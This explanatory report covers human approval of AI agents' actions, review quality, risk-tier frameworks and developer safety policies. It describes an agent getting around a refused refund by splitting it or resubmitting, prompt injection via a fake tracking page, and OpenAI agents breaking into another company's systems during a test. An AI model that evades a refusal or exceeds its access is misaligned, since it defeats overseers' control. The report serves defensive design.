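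Developers can easily get this binding wrong. *ADR-132*, a design record in the documentation of the open-source web publishing system TYPO3, describes agent software with two approval screens. One screen used a digest, a short code computed from the request, to check that the reviewer had seen the current version. The other had no such check, so a reviewer could approve a request that the screen had never displayed. The first screen's check also ran slightly too early, before the software had reserved the request for processing, so the request could change in between. In response, the developers had the display and the check share one method of computing the digest.

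The software must also log the decision. The TYPO3 developers had already made a run fail if the software couldn't record a change the agent made, but not if it couldn't record the decision that authorised the change. For the $900 refund, the log should record who decided, when, what she answered and what she saw. Without that record, the retailer couldn't tell after a fraud whether she had made a bad decision or somebody had bypassed her. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal published through the internet standards body IETF, would add a receipt that ties a named person's approval to one exact action. It isn't an agreed standard, but it addresses a gap, because an ordinary access log usually proves only which program made the request.

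Finally, the run resumes from the point where it stopped. If the reviewer approves the request, the software sends the saved version, not a new one from the model. If the reviewer refuses, the software returns the reviewer's reasons to the agent, which can explain the decision to the customer. If the run never resumes, the customer gets no answer and will probably complain again, which starts a second request for the same money.

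*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three options for when a reviewer doesn't respond, which are to send another notification, proceed with a safe default or abandon the action. For a refund, the safe default is not to pay. If the system treated silence as approval, actions would go through without review whenever staff were busy, and an attacker could exploit this by submitting requests at the weekend.

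Song recommends testing automatically that the run halts before any side effect and that it obeys both a simulated approval and a simulated refusal. The refusal test is easy to neglect because most real requests will probably be honest. The case for all these steps is based more on reasoning about what can go wrong than on measured results. Song, for instance, illustrates the method with constructed cases and says that they are not controlled experiments.

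### The conditions for meaningful review

An approval gate can work correctly as software even when the person operating it contributes nothing. European data protection law has had to deal with this problem because it restricts decisions made solely by machines, and an organisation might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who always agrees. The test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is that the involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

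The EDPS adopts four similar conditions from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. An employer can't inspect intentions directly, but it can avoid rewarding the wrong ones. More practical requirements for a security gate are that the reviewer has authority, time, competence, and some information from sources other than the agent, and that a refusal is binding.

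Reviewers need to be free to override the system in practice, as well as formally authorized to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The retailer would create the same problem if a manager demanded an explanation for every refused refund but never for an approved one. In its checklist, the EDPS asks employers to write the power to override into the reviewer's task description, which is useful but wouldn't by itself have helped the Polish advisers.

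How much time reviewers spend on each case depends partly on their targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff had to validate automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The EDPS reports that many processed the demands without proper review because their targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The retailer's 50 large refunds and permission changes fit into an hour a day only if each gets about a minute. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case to look at the delivery record and the refund history, all 50 take more than four hours. The retailer has to pay for those hours or accept less than a proper review. In its checklist, the EDPS also proposes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review.

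A reviewer's competence depends on the action being reviewed. An experienced customer-service employee may be good at recognising dishonest refund claims but not know how criminals take over accounts. The retailer may therefore need different reviewers for refunds and permission changes. The EDPS advises employers to include examples of the system's failures in reviewers' training, so that they know what a wrong proposal looks like.

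A reviewer's information can be less independent than it seems. If the agent fetches the courier's record and copies it into the review request, it can be deceived into copying a false one, for example from a fake tracking page linked in the customer's message. The review screen should get the record directly from the courier.

A refusal works only if the agent can't reach the same result another way. Song states that an agent may not get around a denial by using another tool or another agent. After an employee refuses the $900 refund, the support agent could still issue five refunds of $180, each below the $200 limit. It could also keep resubmitting the request until a different employee approved it. The retailer can prevent both by recording the refusal against the order, so that any later refund on that order goes to a person who can see it.

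### Microsoft AI-5 and SCF AAT-16.12

Two published controls show how much of this an organisation would get from a standard list. Microsoft's benchmark includes control AI-5, *Ensure human-in-the-loop*, which is rated "must have" and calls for human review and approval of critical actions. The Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of 1,534 controls, includes AAT-16.12, *Human-in-the-Loop & Escalation*. This control is a single sentence requiring mechanisms for human review of high-risk or ambiguous AI actions, with "clear escalation paths for approval".

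| Condition | Microsoft AI-5 | Secure Controls Framework AAT-16.12 |
|---|---|---|
| The action waits for a decision | Yes, the process pauses | Implied by "approval" |
| Authority | Authorised staff review and approve | Escalation paths, but no stated powers |
| Time | Regular assessment to prevent fatigue, but no limit on workload | Not mentioned |
| Competence | Training on the system, possible attacks and the subject area | Not mentioned |
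| Independent information | Access to contextual data, from an unspecified source | Not mentioned |
| A refusal that holds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

AAT-16.12 is brief and leaves each organisation to work out the details. The retailer could arguably comply merely by having a temporary worker click "yes" on a bare prompt. However, AAT-16.12 usefully includes ambiguous actions. Even a small refund of $60 deserves a person's attention if the courier's record and the customer's photograph contradict each other.

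AI-5 is much more detailed and covers two matters that the five conditions leave out. Microsoft advises organisations to protect the review system itself with encryption and strict access controls. These controls matter because an attacker who can log in as the reviewer does not need to deceive her. Microsoft also advises organisations to test the arrangement with simulated attacks.

Its advice on choosing what to review is less convincing. To save effort, Microsoft suggests reviewing only low-confidence outputs or high-impact decisions. Impact is a sound basis, but confidence is a poor one where somebody may be attacking the system, because a model that has accepted a fake notice as genuine may be entirely confident. The factory example has a related weakness. It uses keyword detection or intent recognition to pick out the voice commands that need a supervisor, so an unusual phrase could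 slip past. The retailer's gate avoids this problem because it sits in front of the refund tool, where the wording of the request makes no difference. An organisation that adopts AI-5 would do well to add the missing requirements on workload, independent evidence and refusals to its own policy.

### Plans, batches, AI approvers and incomprehensible actions

Some agents ask a person to approve a whole plan before they begin. A plan is easier to read than a long series of technical steps, and it can reveal a purpose that no single step makes obvious. Approving a plan counts as reviewing the refund only if the plan specifies the important details, as in "Refund $900 for this order to the original card." If the plan is "Investigate the complaint and compensate the customer," the agent chooses the amount and the recipient, so the employee has given it permission to make refunds without reviewing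 one. Wang and colleagues describe a sensible compromise used by Devin, a programming agent that asks for approval of its plan and later submits the finished code changes for a separate review. The retailer could likewise have an employee approve the plan and still require a separate approval before the payment.

Reviewing actions in batches is easier to justify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to present five file changes together instead of interrupting the user five times. A batch may improve the review, because an employee who sees all 30 large refunds in one list might notice that four are going to the same address. She is still reviewing each refund if she can see its details and refuse it without refusing the others. An "approve all" button below a total doesn't meet this standard. Wang and colleagues found that the most common way of reducing prompts is an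 "always allow" option, which also fails the standard because it authorises future requests that nobody has seen.

An agent can also approve another agent's action, and Feng and colleagues explicitly allow the user in their scale to be an AI, but such approval isn't human review, however well it works. Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, since the same text may deceive both. They add that none of the 21 systems relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This is decent evidence of what companies were willing to sell in early 2026. Whether people make better decisions is a separate question with its own evidence, and Wang and colleagues themselves complain that users turn into "OK-button machines".

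A second model may still be worth having. It could reject obvious fraud before a person spends time on it, and would be harder to deceive if it saw only the order data, not the customer's message. The retailer should count it as an enhanced control and label its decisions as automated in the log, so that an auditor who reads "approved" doesn't assume a person reviewed the case.

The most awkward case is a reviewer who has authority and time but can't understand the action. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS quotes her as saying that the monitor has "an impossible task". Feng and colleagues concede that involving users in work too complex for them may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

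When a reviewer can't understand an action, the problem is often only how it is presented. If a permission change appears as a row of account codes, ordinary software can translate it into a statement that a new email address will gain control of a particular customer's account. Asking the agent to explain the codes is worse, because the reviewer then judges the agent's description instead of the change.

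Other actions are hard for any reviewer to assess. Suppose the retailer later lets an agent rewrite its fraud-scoring software, and the agent proposes thousands of lines of new code overnight. If an employee approves the code after a quick look the next morning, her review provides no protection. It only gives the retailer someone to blame, a use of human oversight that the EDPS specifically warns against. The retailer would do better to test the new code on a copy of last month's orders, apply it to a small share of new ones and keep the old version ready. If it can't take these precautions, it shouldn't let the agent make the change.

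## Giving a system a risk level

Careful human review is expensive, so an organisation has to decide, before anything goes wrong, which of its AI systems need it. Most published methods rate each system on several points and turn the ratings into a risk level, which determines the tier of controls. The retailer's support agent could end up in the middle or top tier, depending on the method and who does the scoring.

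### Likelihood, harm and attackers who choose

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. The retailer can estimate the likelihood of an honest mistake by counting past ones. Suppose an audit of 1,500 small refunds finds three in which the agent misread a courier's delivery code. At 150 small refunds a day, the retailer can expect about two such mistakes a week.

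Counting works much less well for attacks. NIST advises assessors to consider an attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, but the retailer knows little about these. A year without a stolen account might mean that the retailer's controls work, or only that no criminal has noticed the agent yet. Attackers also adapt to the safeguards they find, which NIST calls threat shifting. For example, if the retailer reviews every refund above $200, dishonest customers will learn to claim $195.

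A common formula for risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm it would do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on such formulas can misdirect spending on protection against terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give several examples. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He carries out the third, so his use of the ranking makes it wrong.

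Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker should prefer B, so the defender seems to do best by protecting B's target heavily. This saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both lightly.

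Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance it wouldn't, and if so he switches to A. Protecting B heavily still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting both now saves 576,000. The defender's best choice has changed even though the defender has learned nothing new about either target. Brown and Cox therefore recommend considering the full range of probabilities the attacker might act on, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss.

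A large retailer sees enough small refund frauds to have useful statistics about them. Its estimates are least reliable for the attacks that should matter most to the risk level, which are rare and have large consequences, such as the theft of the whole customer database. For these attacks, it is safer to grade the possible harm and how easily someone could cause it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) takes a similar approach. It rates the feasibility of each known attack technique from 0 to 3, and assumes that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying. It explicitly does not treat the rating as a probability.

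### Averaging the scores or taking the highest

Assessors commonly combine a system's scores by either averaging them or taking the highest. Of the two, only averaging lets a low score make up for a high one.

FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), is the standard example of using the highest rating to set a system's risk level. An agency rates each type of information the system holds for leaks, alterations and loss of access, and keeps the highest rating in each of these three categories. A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), then makes the highest of the three the level of the whole system.

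In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement body's investigative files rate high for leaks and moderate for the other two categories. The federal rule treats a system holding these files as high-impact, although averaging the ratings (with low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3) would give 2.33, which rounds to moderate. The federal rule seems right, because informants' names need just as much protection even if a power cut would do only moderate damage. Another reason, according to NIST, is that the three kinds of harm depend on each other. For example, a thief who steals a password can then alter records and lock out their owner.

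The support agent would probably be rated moderate. A leak of customer records or a change of account ownership could seriously harm customers, but it would rarely threaten anyone's life, which is the threshold for high impact on individuals. If the agent stopped working, employees could still answer customers, though more slowly, so loss of access is rated low.

FIPS 199 measures only the size of the harm, and NIST tells agencies to combine the result with information about threats and weaknesses. A more serious limitation for AI agents is that agencies grade the information a system holds, not what the system can do with it. NIST assumed, "in the interest of simplification", that the information would give an adequate worst case for the programs as well. A search tool that can only read customer records and an agent that can reassign accounts would therefore get the same grade. NIST's own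 example of a power plant's control system suggests that this assumption may not always hold. The plant's managers raise the rating for leaks above the formula's result because the formula doesn't account for how much outsiders could learn from the system's own workings. NIST still lists the February 2004 text as the final version.

NIST warns that the total harm may also exceed the assessed worst case when the same risk occurs repeatedly. The retailer should therefore rate the worst day it can imagine for the agent, not the worst single refund or lookup.

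### The TrustX framework

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, grades agents by what they can do as well as the data they hold. It is abbreviated ARC but is separate from Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, which has the same abbreviation. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column below gives plausible scores for the support agent before the retailer adds any controls. At that stage, nobody is watching the agent, it can open any record and email anyone, and it remembers earlier conversations.

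| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising only | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
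| System reach | One internal system | Other domains or other companies' systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible actions | Irreversible or cascading effects | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive data | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | 2 |
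| Aggregation risk | No build-up of data | Build-up across sessions or by inference | 3 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 3 |

The total is 30 and the average is 2.5. The agent scores 3 for action authority because it pays refunds, and 3 for reversibility because nobody can take back a leaked record. It also uses the courier's tracking service, which belongs to another company.

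The assessor separately picks one of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues defined, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. The scores and the role together determine the tier.

| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
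| 3, high | Any score is 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

A Tier 3 agent may also need the board's approval before it goes into use. The support agent has eight 3s, any one of which would have put it in Tier 3.

A much simpler agent might check the retailer's public web pages for broken links overnight without supervision. It scores 3 for autonomy and 1 on the other eleven dimensions, an average of 1.17, and goes into Tier 3. Another agent edits confidential documents in several internal systems, supervises other agents and scores 2 on all twelve dimensions. Its average is higher, at 2.00, but it goes into Tier 2. The retailer would have to consider outside validation and reports to regulators for the link checker but not for the document editor.

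Liu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is persuasive when a score of 3 stands for a serious harm. One of their example systems advises staff using regulated medical or financial data. It averages only 1.42, but its single 3, for data sensitivity, rightly puts it in Tier 3. The argument is weaker for autonomy, because an unsupervised agent is dangerous only if it can do something harmful.

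The average never changes the agent's tier. If the highest score is 1, every score is 1, so the average is 1 and the agent is in Tier 1. If the highest score is 2 or 3, the agent is in Tier 2 or Tier 3 respectively, whatever the average. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already puts the agent above Tier 1. Leaving out dimensions that don't apply to an agent, as the framework allows, doesn't change this.

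The user's role matters slightly more. Liu and colleagues let autonomy levels 3 and 4 raise an agent that is borderline between low and medium, but an agent whose scores are all 1 is well below the 1.5 threshold. Level 5 can change the tier. An observer with an emergency off-switch might justify an autonomy score of 2, because a person can intervene, but level 5 would still put the agent in Tier 3.

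Under the stated rules, averaging does not help to separate low from medium risk, although Liu and colleagues say it does. Changing the rules so that it did could make the results worse. For example, if an agent with no 3s stayed in Tier 1, the lowest tier, whenever its average was below 1.5, their typical transaction agent, which averages 1.25, would drop into that tier. Using the highest score, with the exception for level 5, gives the same results as the published rule and is easier to explain to a board.

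Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing payments and purchases, but score them 1 for action authority, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives a 3 for executing transactions, which would raise the average to 1.42 and move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They also class customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as autonomous agents, which they put in Tier 3. The retailer's support agent fits both the transaction and autonomous descriptions, so copying a profile could put it in either tier. This is a good reason to follow Liu and colleagues' advice to score each system individually.

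Liu and colleagues place four of their seven typical agents in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a question-and-answer assistant that remembers the current conversation scores 2 for persistence, which is too high for Tier 1. They acknowledge that their method may seem too restrictive, but argue that early strictness leads to better products in the long run. In the meantime, if most systems qualify for the strictest controls, the tiers no longer help the retailer decide where to use its employees' limited time.

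### How human review can remove the reason for itself

Some scores depend on the controls already in place, so the TrustX rubric allows the same circular reasoning as the OCC's criteria. Suppose the retailer has an agent that corrects warehouse stock counts overnight. A wrong count could make the shop sell hundreds of items it doesn't have. The retailer scores the agent with the TrustX rubric but uses the three-tier model, in which the top tier requires a person's approval. The reasoning then runs as follows:

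1. With nobody supervising it, the stock agent scores 3 for autonomy and 1 or 2 for everything else.
2. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier.
3. The top tier requires a person to approve the agent's changes.
4. Once an employee approves every change, the agent scores 1 for autonomy.
5. Its highest remaining score is 2, so it belongs in the middle tier.
6. The middle tier doesn't require approval, so the retailer may stop reviewing the changes.

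If the retailer stops, the autonomy score returns to 3 and the reasoning starts again. This happens even though the retailer has applied the rules correctly, because it is using the current score to decide whether to keep a control that produced that score.

Premises 2 and 4 are in the TrustX rules, while premises 3 and 6 come from the three-tier model. A company that followed TrustX alone would keep some human oversight, because the lowest tier includes it. But "basic" oversight could mean watching the agent instead of approving its changes, and the company could drop the outside validation in Tier 3.

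Premise 5 is false for the support agent. It can still pay refunds after an employee starts reviewing its actions, so it stays in Tier 3. The highest score sets the tier, so the circularity affects only agents that are in the top tier solely because they lack supervision. If the scores were averaged instead, review could lower the tier of any agent just above a threshold, including one that handles large payments.

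Controls other than human review can also lower a system's risk scores. In the TrustX rubric, a fresh environment for each conversation lowers the persistence score, and restrictions on outgoing email lower the data egress score. Likelihood scores have the same weakness, which is how Khoo and colleagues' hypothetical research agent lost its requirement for trusted model providers.

### Scoring inherent risk first

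The usual remedy is to score inherent risk first, use that score to choose the controls, and then score residual risk. NIST requires federal agencies to work in this order, determining a system's impact level before they consider which security controls it needs.

This breaks the circle at premise 5. The stock agent's inherent risk level is its risk level when nobody reviews its changes, so starting a review doesn't lower it or remove the requirement for approval. The retailer uses the residual score separately, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the retailer can add controls or not run the agent.

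The order works only if the first score leaves out controls. But NIST allows assessors to consider existing controls when they estimate likelihood, so a score based on likelihood and harm may already partly reflect residual risk. Assessors also have to decide what counts as a control. Removing the retailer's agent's tool for changing account permissions lowers its inherent risk. An approval gate on that tool is a control and leaves the inherent risk unchanged, because the agent could still make a harmful change if a careless employee approved a bad request. Assessors can check for this difference by assuming that each safeguard fails and asking whether the agent could then do the harm.

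Scoring inherent risk first leaves a harsh rule just as harsh. The link checker would stay in Tier 3 permanently, because its inherent autonomy score is 3 and review could not change it. A better solution is to assume that every agent is unsupervised and leave autonomy out of the first score. The link checker then scores 1 on every remaining factor and drops to Tier 1. The support agent stays in Tier 3 because of its power over money and data, and the stock agent falls in Tier 2. If the retailer thinks the risk of wrong stock counts justifies requiring a person's approval, it should raise the score for the harm they cause.

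The TrustX rubric is less useful for measuring residual risk. Suppose the retailer gives the support agent a fresh environment for each conversation, restricts its access and its email, and has an employee watch it. The agent's scores for autonomy, persistence, aggregation and egress might each fall from 3 to 2. The average would drop from 2.5 to 2.17, but the agent would still be in Tier 3. The daily refund cap and the approval gate for large refunds would not change any scores, because the agent could still make small refunds by itself.

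The retailer would learn more from concrete quantities. With a cap of $30,000, for example, it knows the most that small refunds could cost in a day and can compare that figure with the loss it is willing to bear. An average of 2.17 has no obvious meaning in money or in customers harmed.

### Where different models place human review

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a framework for the whole life of an agent built on a language model, from specification to monitoring in use. Its four tiers are based on the likely consequences of failure, without numerical scoring.

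| Tier | Consequences of failure | Examples | Evidence and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems | Formal safety analysis, independent attack testing, a person able to intervene before harm becomes irreversible |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Deploying code, personnel decisions, managing financial accounts | Extensive structured testing, documented oversight |
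| Moderate | Limited | Generating content, research assistance, scheduling | Standard evaluations, automated monitoring |
| Low | Easy to verify | Finding information, drafting that a person reviews | A light self-assessment |

The support agent would most naturally be rated High, because the retailer can usually recover money or restore an account. Syed and colleagues would then expect documented oversight, but they don't require a person to approve each large refund.

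Even for critical systems, they set no fixed time within which a person must be able to intervene. The limit depends on how quickly harm could realistically happen. This can help the retailer choose between approving actions and watching them. Only prior approval can stop a refund that leaves the company's account in seconds, but an employee who is watching could still cancel a change of email address that takes effect a day later.

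The lowest tier is slightly circular, since drafting that a person reviews counts as low-risk partly because of the review. Syed and colleagues' main example, an agent that drafts clinical notes for a physician to approve, can look like the same kind of work, but they class it as Critical. An error in a medical record can injure a patient. They handle this agent in the right order, because the team confirms the risk tier when it specifies the system and only then designs the physician's approval. Before the agent goes into use, somebody responsible has to accept the documented residual risks. Syed and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

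Published models seem to differ on where human review belongs. TrustX includes basic human oversight in its lowest tier, and Singapore's framework requires organisations to adopt some human-approval controls. Syed and colleagues ask for documented oversight only in the High tier and above. Microsoft's control AI-5 and NIST's request for information reserve approval for critical or consequential actions.

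Much of the disagreement comes from using "human oversight" for two different jobs. Every system should have a person who is responsible for it and can switch it off, which takes little work. Approving individual actions takes much more. The retailer should specify which job it means in each tier, because "human oversight" alone could describe a manager who reads a monthly report.

The human involvement that the TrustX examples mention for Tier 3 is outside validation and possibly the board's approval of the whole system. An organisation could have both and still let its agent pay a $900 refund that no employee has seen.

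### Whether different assessors reach the same level

A risk level is of limited use if it depends on who assigned it. NIST warns that different experts can produce significantly different ratings unless each value has a clear definition or good examples. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of TrustX. They scored their seven typical agents themselves, so there is no second set of scores to compare with theirs.

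Assessors could easily give the support agent different but reasonable scores for blast radius. One wrong refund affects a single customer, which suggests a 1. But the agent deals with the public, and the rubric gives public-facing systems a 3.

The closest evidence comes from related tasks. Huang and colleagues had two assessors rate the strength of 30 security controls on a four-point scale. The assessors gave identical ratings in 60% of cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7%. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly good agreement for a security assessment, but the assessors were rating individual controls, with a scoring guide and specific files to inspect.

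Agreement was much worse in *MedSkillAudit* (2026), which tested an audit method for "skills", add-ons that extend what medical research agents can do. Two experts gave the same ranked verdict on 28 of 75 skills (37.3%) and were within one rank of each other on 74.7%, with a kappa of 0.27. The experts had not first agreed on reference examples, which probably explains part of the difference. An organisation that gives its staff a new rubric without training would be in a similar position.

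*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people agree on the risk level of a whole system. Five AI ethics experts read a summary of two systems and judged the level of each under the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. All five considered a tool that ranks job applicants to be high-risk. For a tool that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics from them, three answered high-risk, one answered prohibited and one could not tell.

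Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose the medical tool because its classification was open to dispute, so the split does not indicate how often experts would disagree about ordinary systems. Most of the experts accepted every fact that the researchers' software had extracted about the tool but still disagreed about its risk level, so agreement on the facts isn't enough to settle it.

None of these studies had several assessors use a tier framework to grade the security of the same AI agent, so there is no direct evidence that two competent people using TrustX, or Syed and colleagues' four tiers, would put the support agent in the same tier.

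Small scoring disagreements matter more when the highest score decides the tier than when the average does. The document editor's correct score is 2 on all twelve dimensions. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one wrong 3, which would put the agent in the top tier by mistake. Under averaging, one such error would raise the result by only 0.08. The highest-score rule is still safer for security, because low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger, but it needs more careful scoring.

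Careful scoring takes less work than reviewing refunds all year. Two employees can score an agent separately, write a reason beside each score and then compare. NIST recommends recording reasons because they make an assessment easier to reproduce. If the employees disagree in a way that would change the tier, the retailer can apply the stricter tier until they resolve it. They shouldn't just average the scores. If one employee gives the support agent 1 for blast radius and the other gives it 3, a 2 matches neither reading, and the next pair of assessors will have the same disagreement. The retailer needs to decide whether the score refers to one wrong action or to everything the agent could do in a day, and write that into the rubric.

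## Tiers for models, systems and single actions

The two employees disagree about blast radius because one is grading a single action, the wrong refund, while the other is grading the whole system, including everything the agent could do in a day. Companies that train AI models instead grade what a model could do no matter who uses it. An organisation can attach tiers to models, systems or actions, and its choice determines whether people approve the release of a model, the launch of a support agent or a single $900 refund.

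### Models: the developers' frameworks

Some dangers are present wherever a model is used, and for these it makes sense to grade the model itself. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a retailer that rents it for customer support could do little about that and probably wouldn't think to check. The developer can test for such abilities before anyone builds a product on the model. The developer can also protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters, logs and approval gates that other companies have added to it.

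Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties safeguards to capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework matched capability levels to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce those safeguards in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage from a trusted position, and one concerns the automation of research.

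For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises particular safeguards, such as filters against requests for help with weapons. But for the industry as a whole, it mostly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and it concedes that they may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Outsiders can spot a missing safeguard much more easily than a weak argument, though this flexibility may suit a field where nobody can predict the right safeguards.

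OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels because they had not affected its decisions. OpenAI grades a model's capability first and then considers the residual risk with safeguards in place, which avoids the circular reasoning found in some other schemes.

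GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as a plan. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The incident and the grade together slowed OpenAI down, at considerable cost, but the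 company was still working out the standard for its top tier after it had built a model that belonged there.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels and adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the added levels but calls the new governance section thin.

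| Developer | Who signs off | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must also approve if the case depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group | A board committee oversees the decisions |
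| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | The commentary finds limited external accountability |

At all three companies, the people who give approval either work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisory group. None of these people sees what a customer's agent does with the model afterwards.

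The model's tier can still affect the retailer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of Astra whenever an outside customer's system uses it with tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action. If it intervenes while the retailer's own software is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The retailer should plan for refunds that stop halfway and treat them like unanswered approval requests, withholding the payment and telling an employee.

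Model tiers are of very little help in judging the refunds themselves. OpenAI reserves its framework for severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Far smaller losses could bankrupt the retailer. Even at the model level, capability isn't the only factor. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how an AI system is used, specifically how heavily people rely on it and which sensitive assets it can reach.

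### Systems: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The same model can tidy up product descriptions for one company and reject job applicants for another. Grading the system takes this difference into account. It also suits harms that no single action reveals. If a recruitment tool ranked older applicants slightly too low, an employee checking one ranking would probably find it plausible, and the bias would show only across hundreds of applicants. Grading systems is also practical for regulators, who can identify a system and a responsible company before the system has done anything.

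The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, or when its purpose appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

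Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person monitors the system, can be enough if that person can intervene in time. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification is an exception.

The 2026 amendments gave companies more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties. The duties are now due to apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

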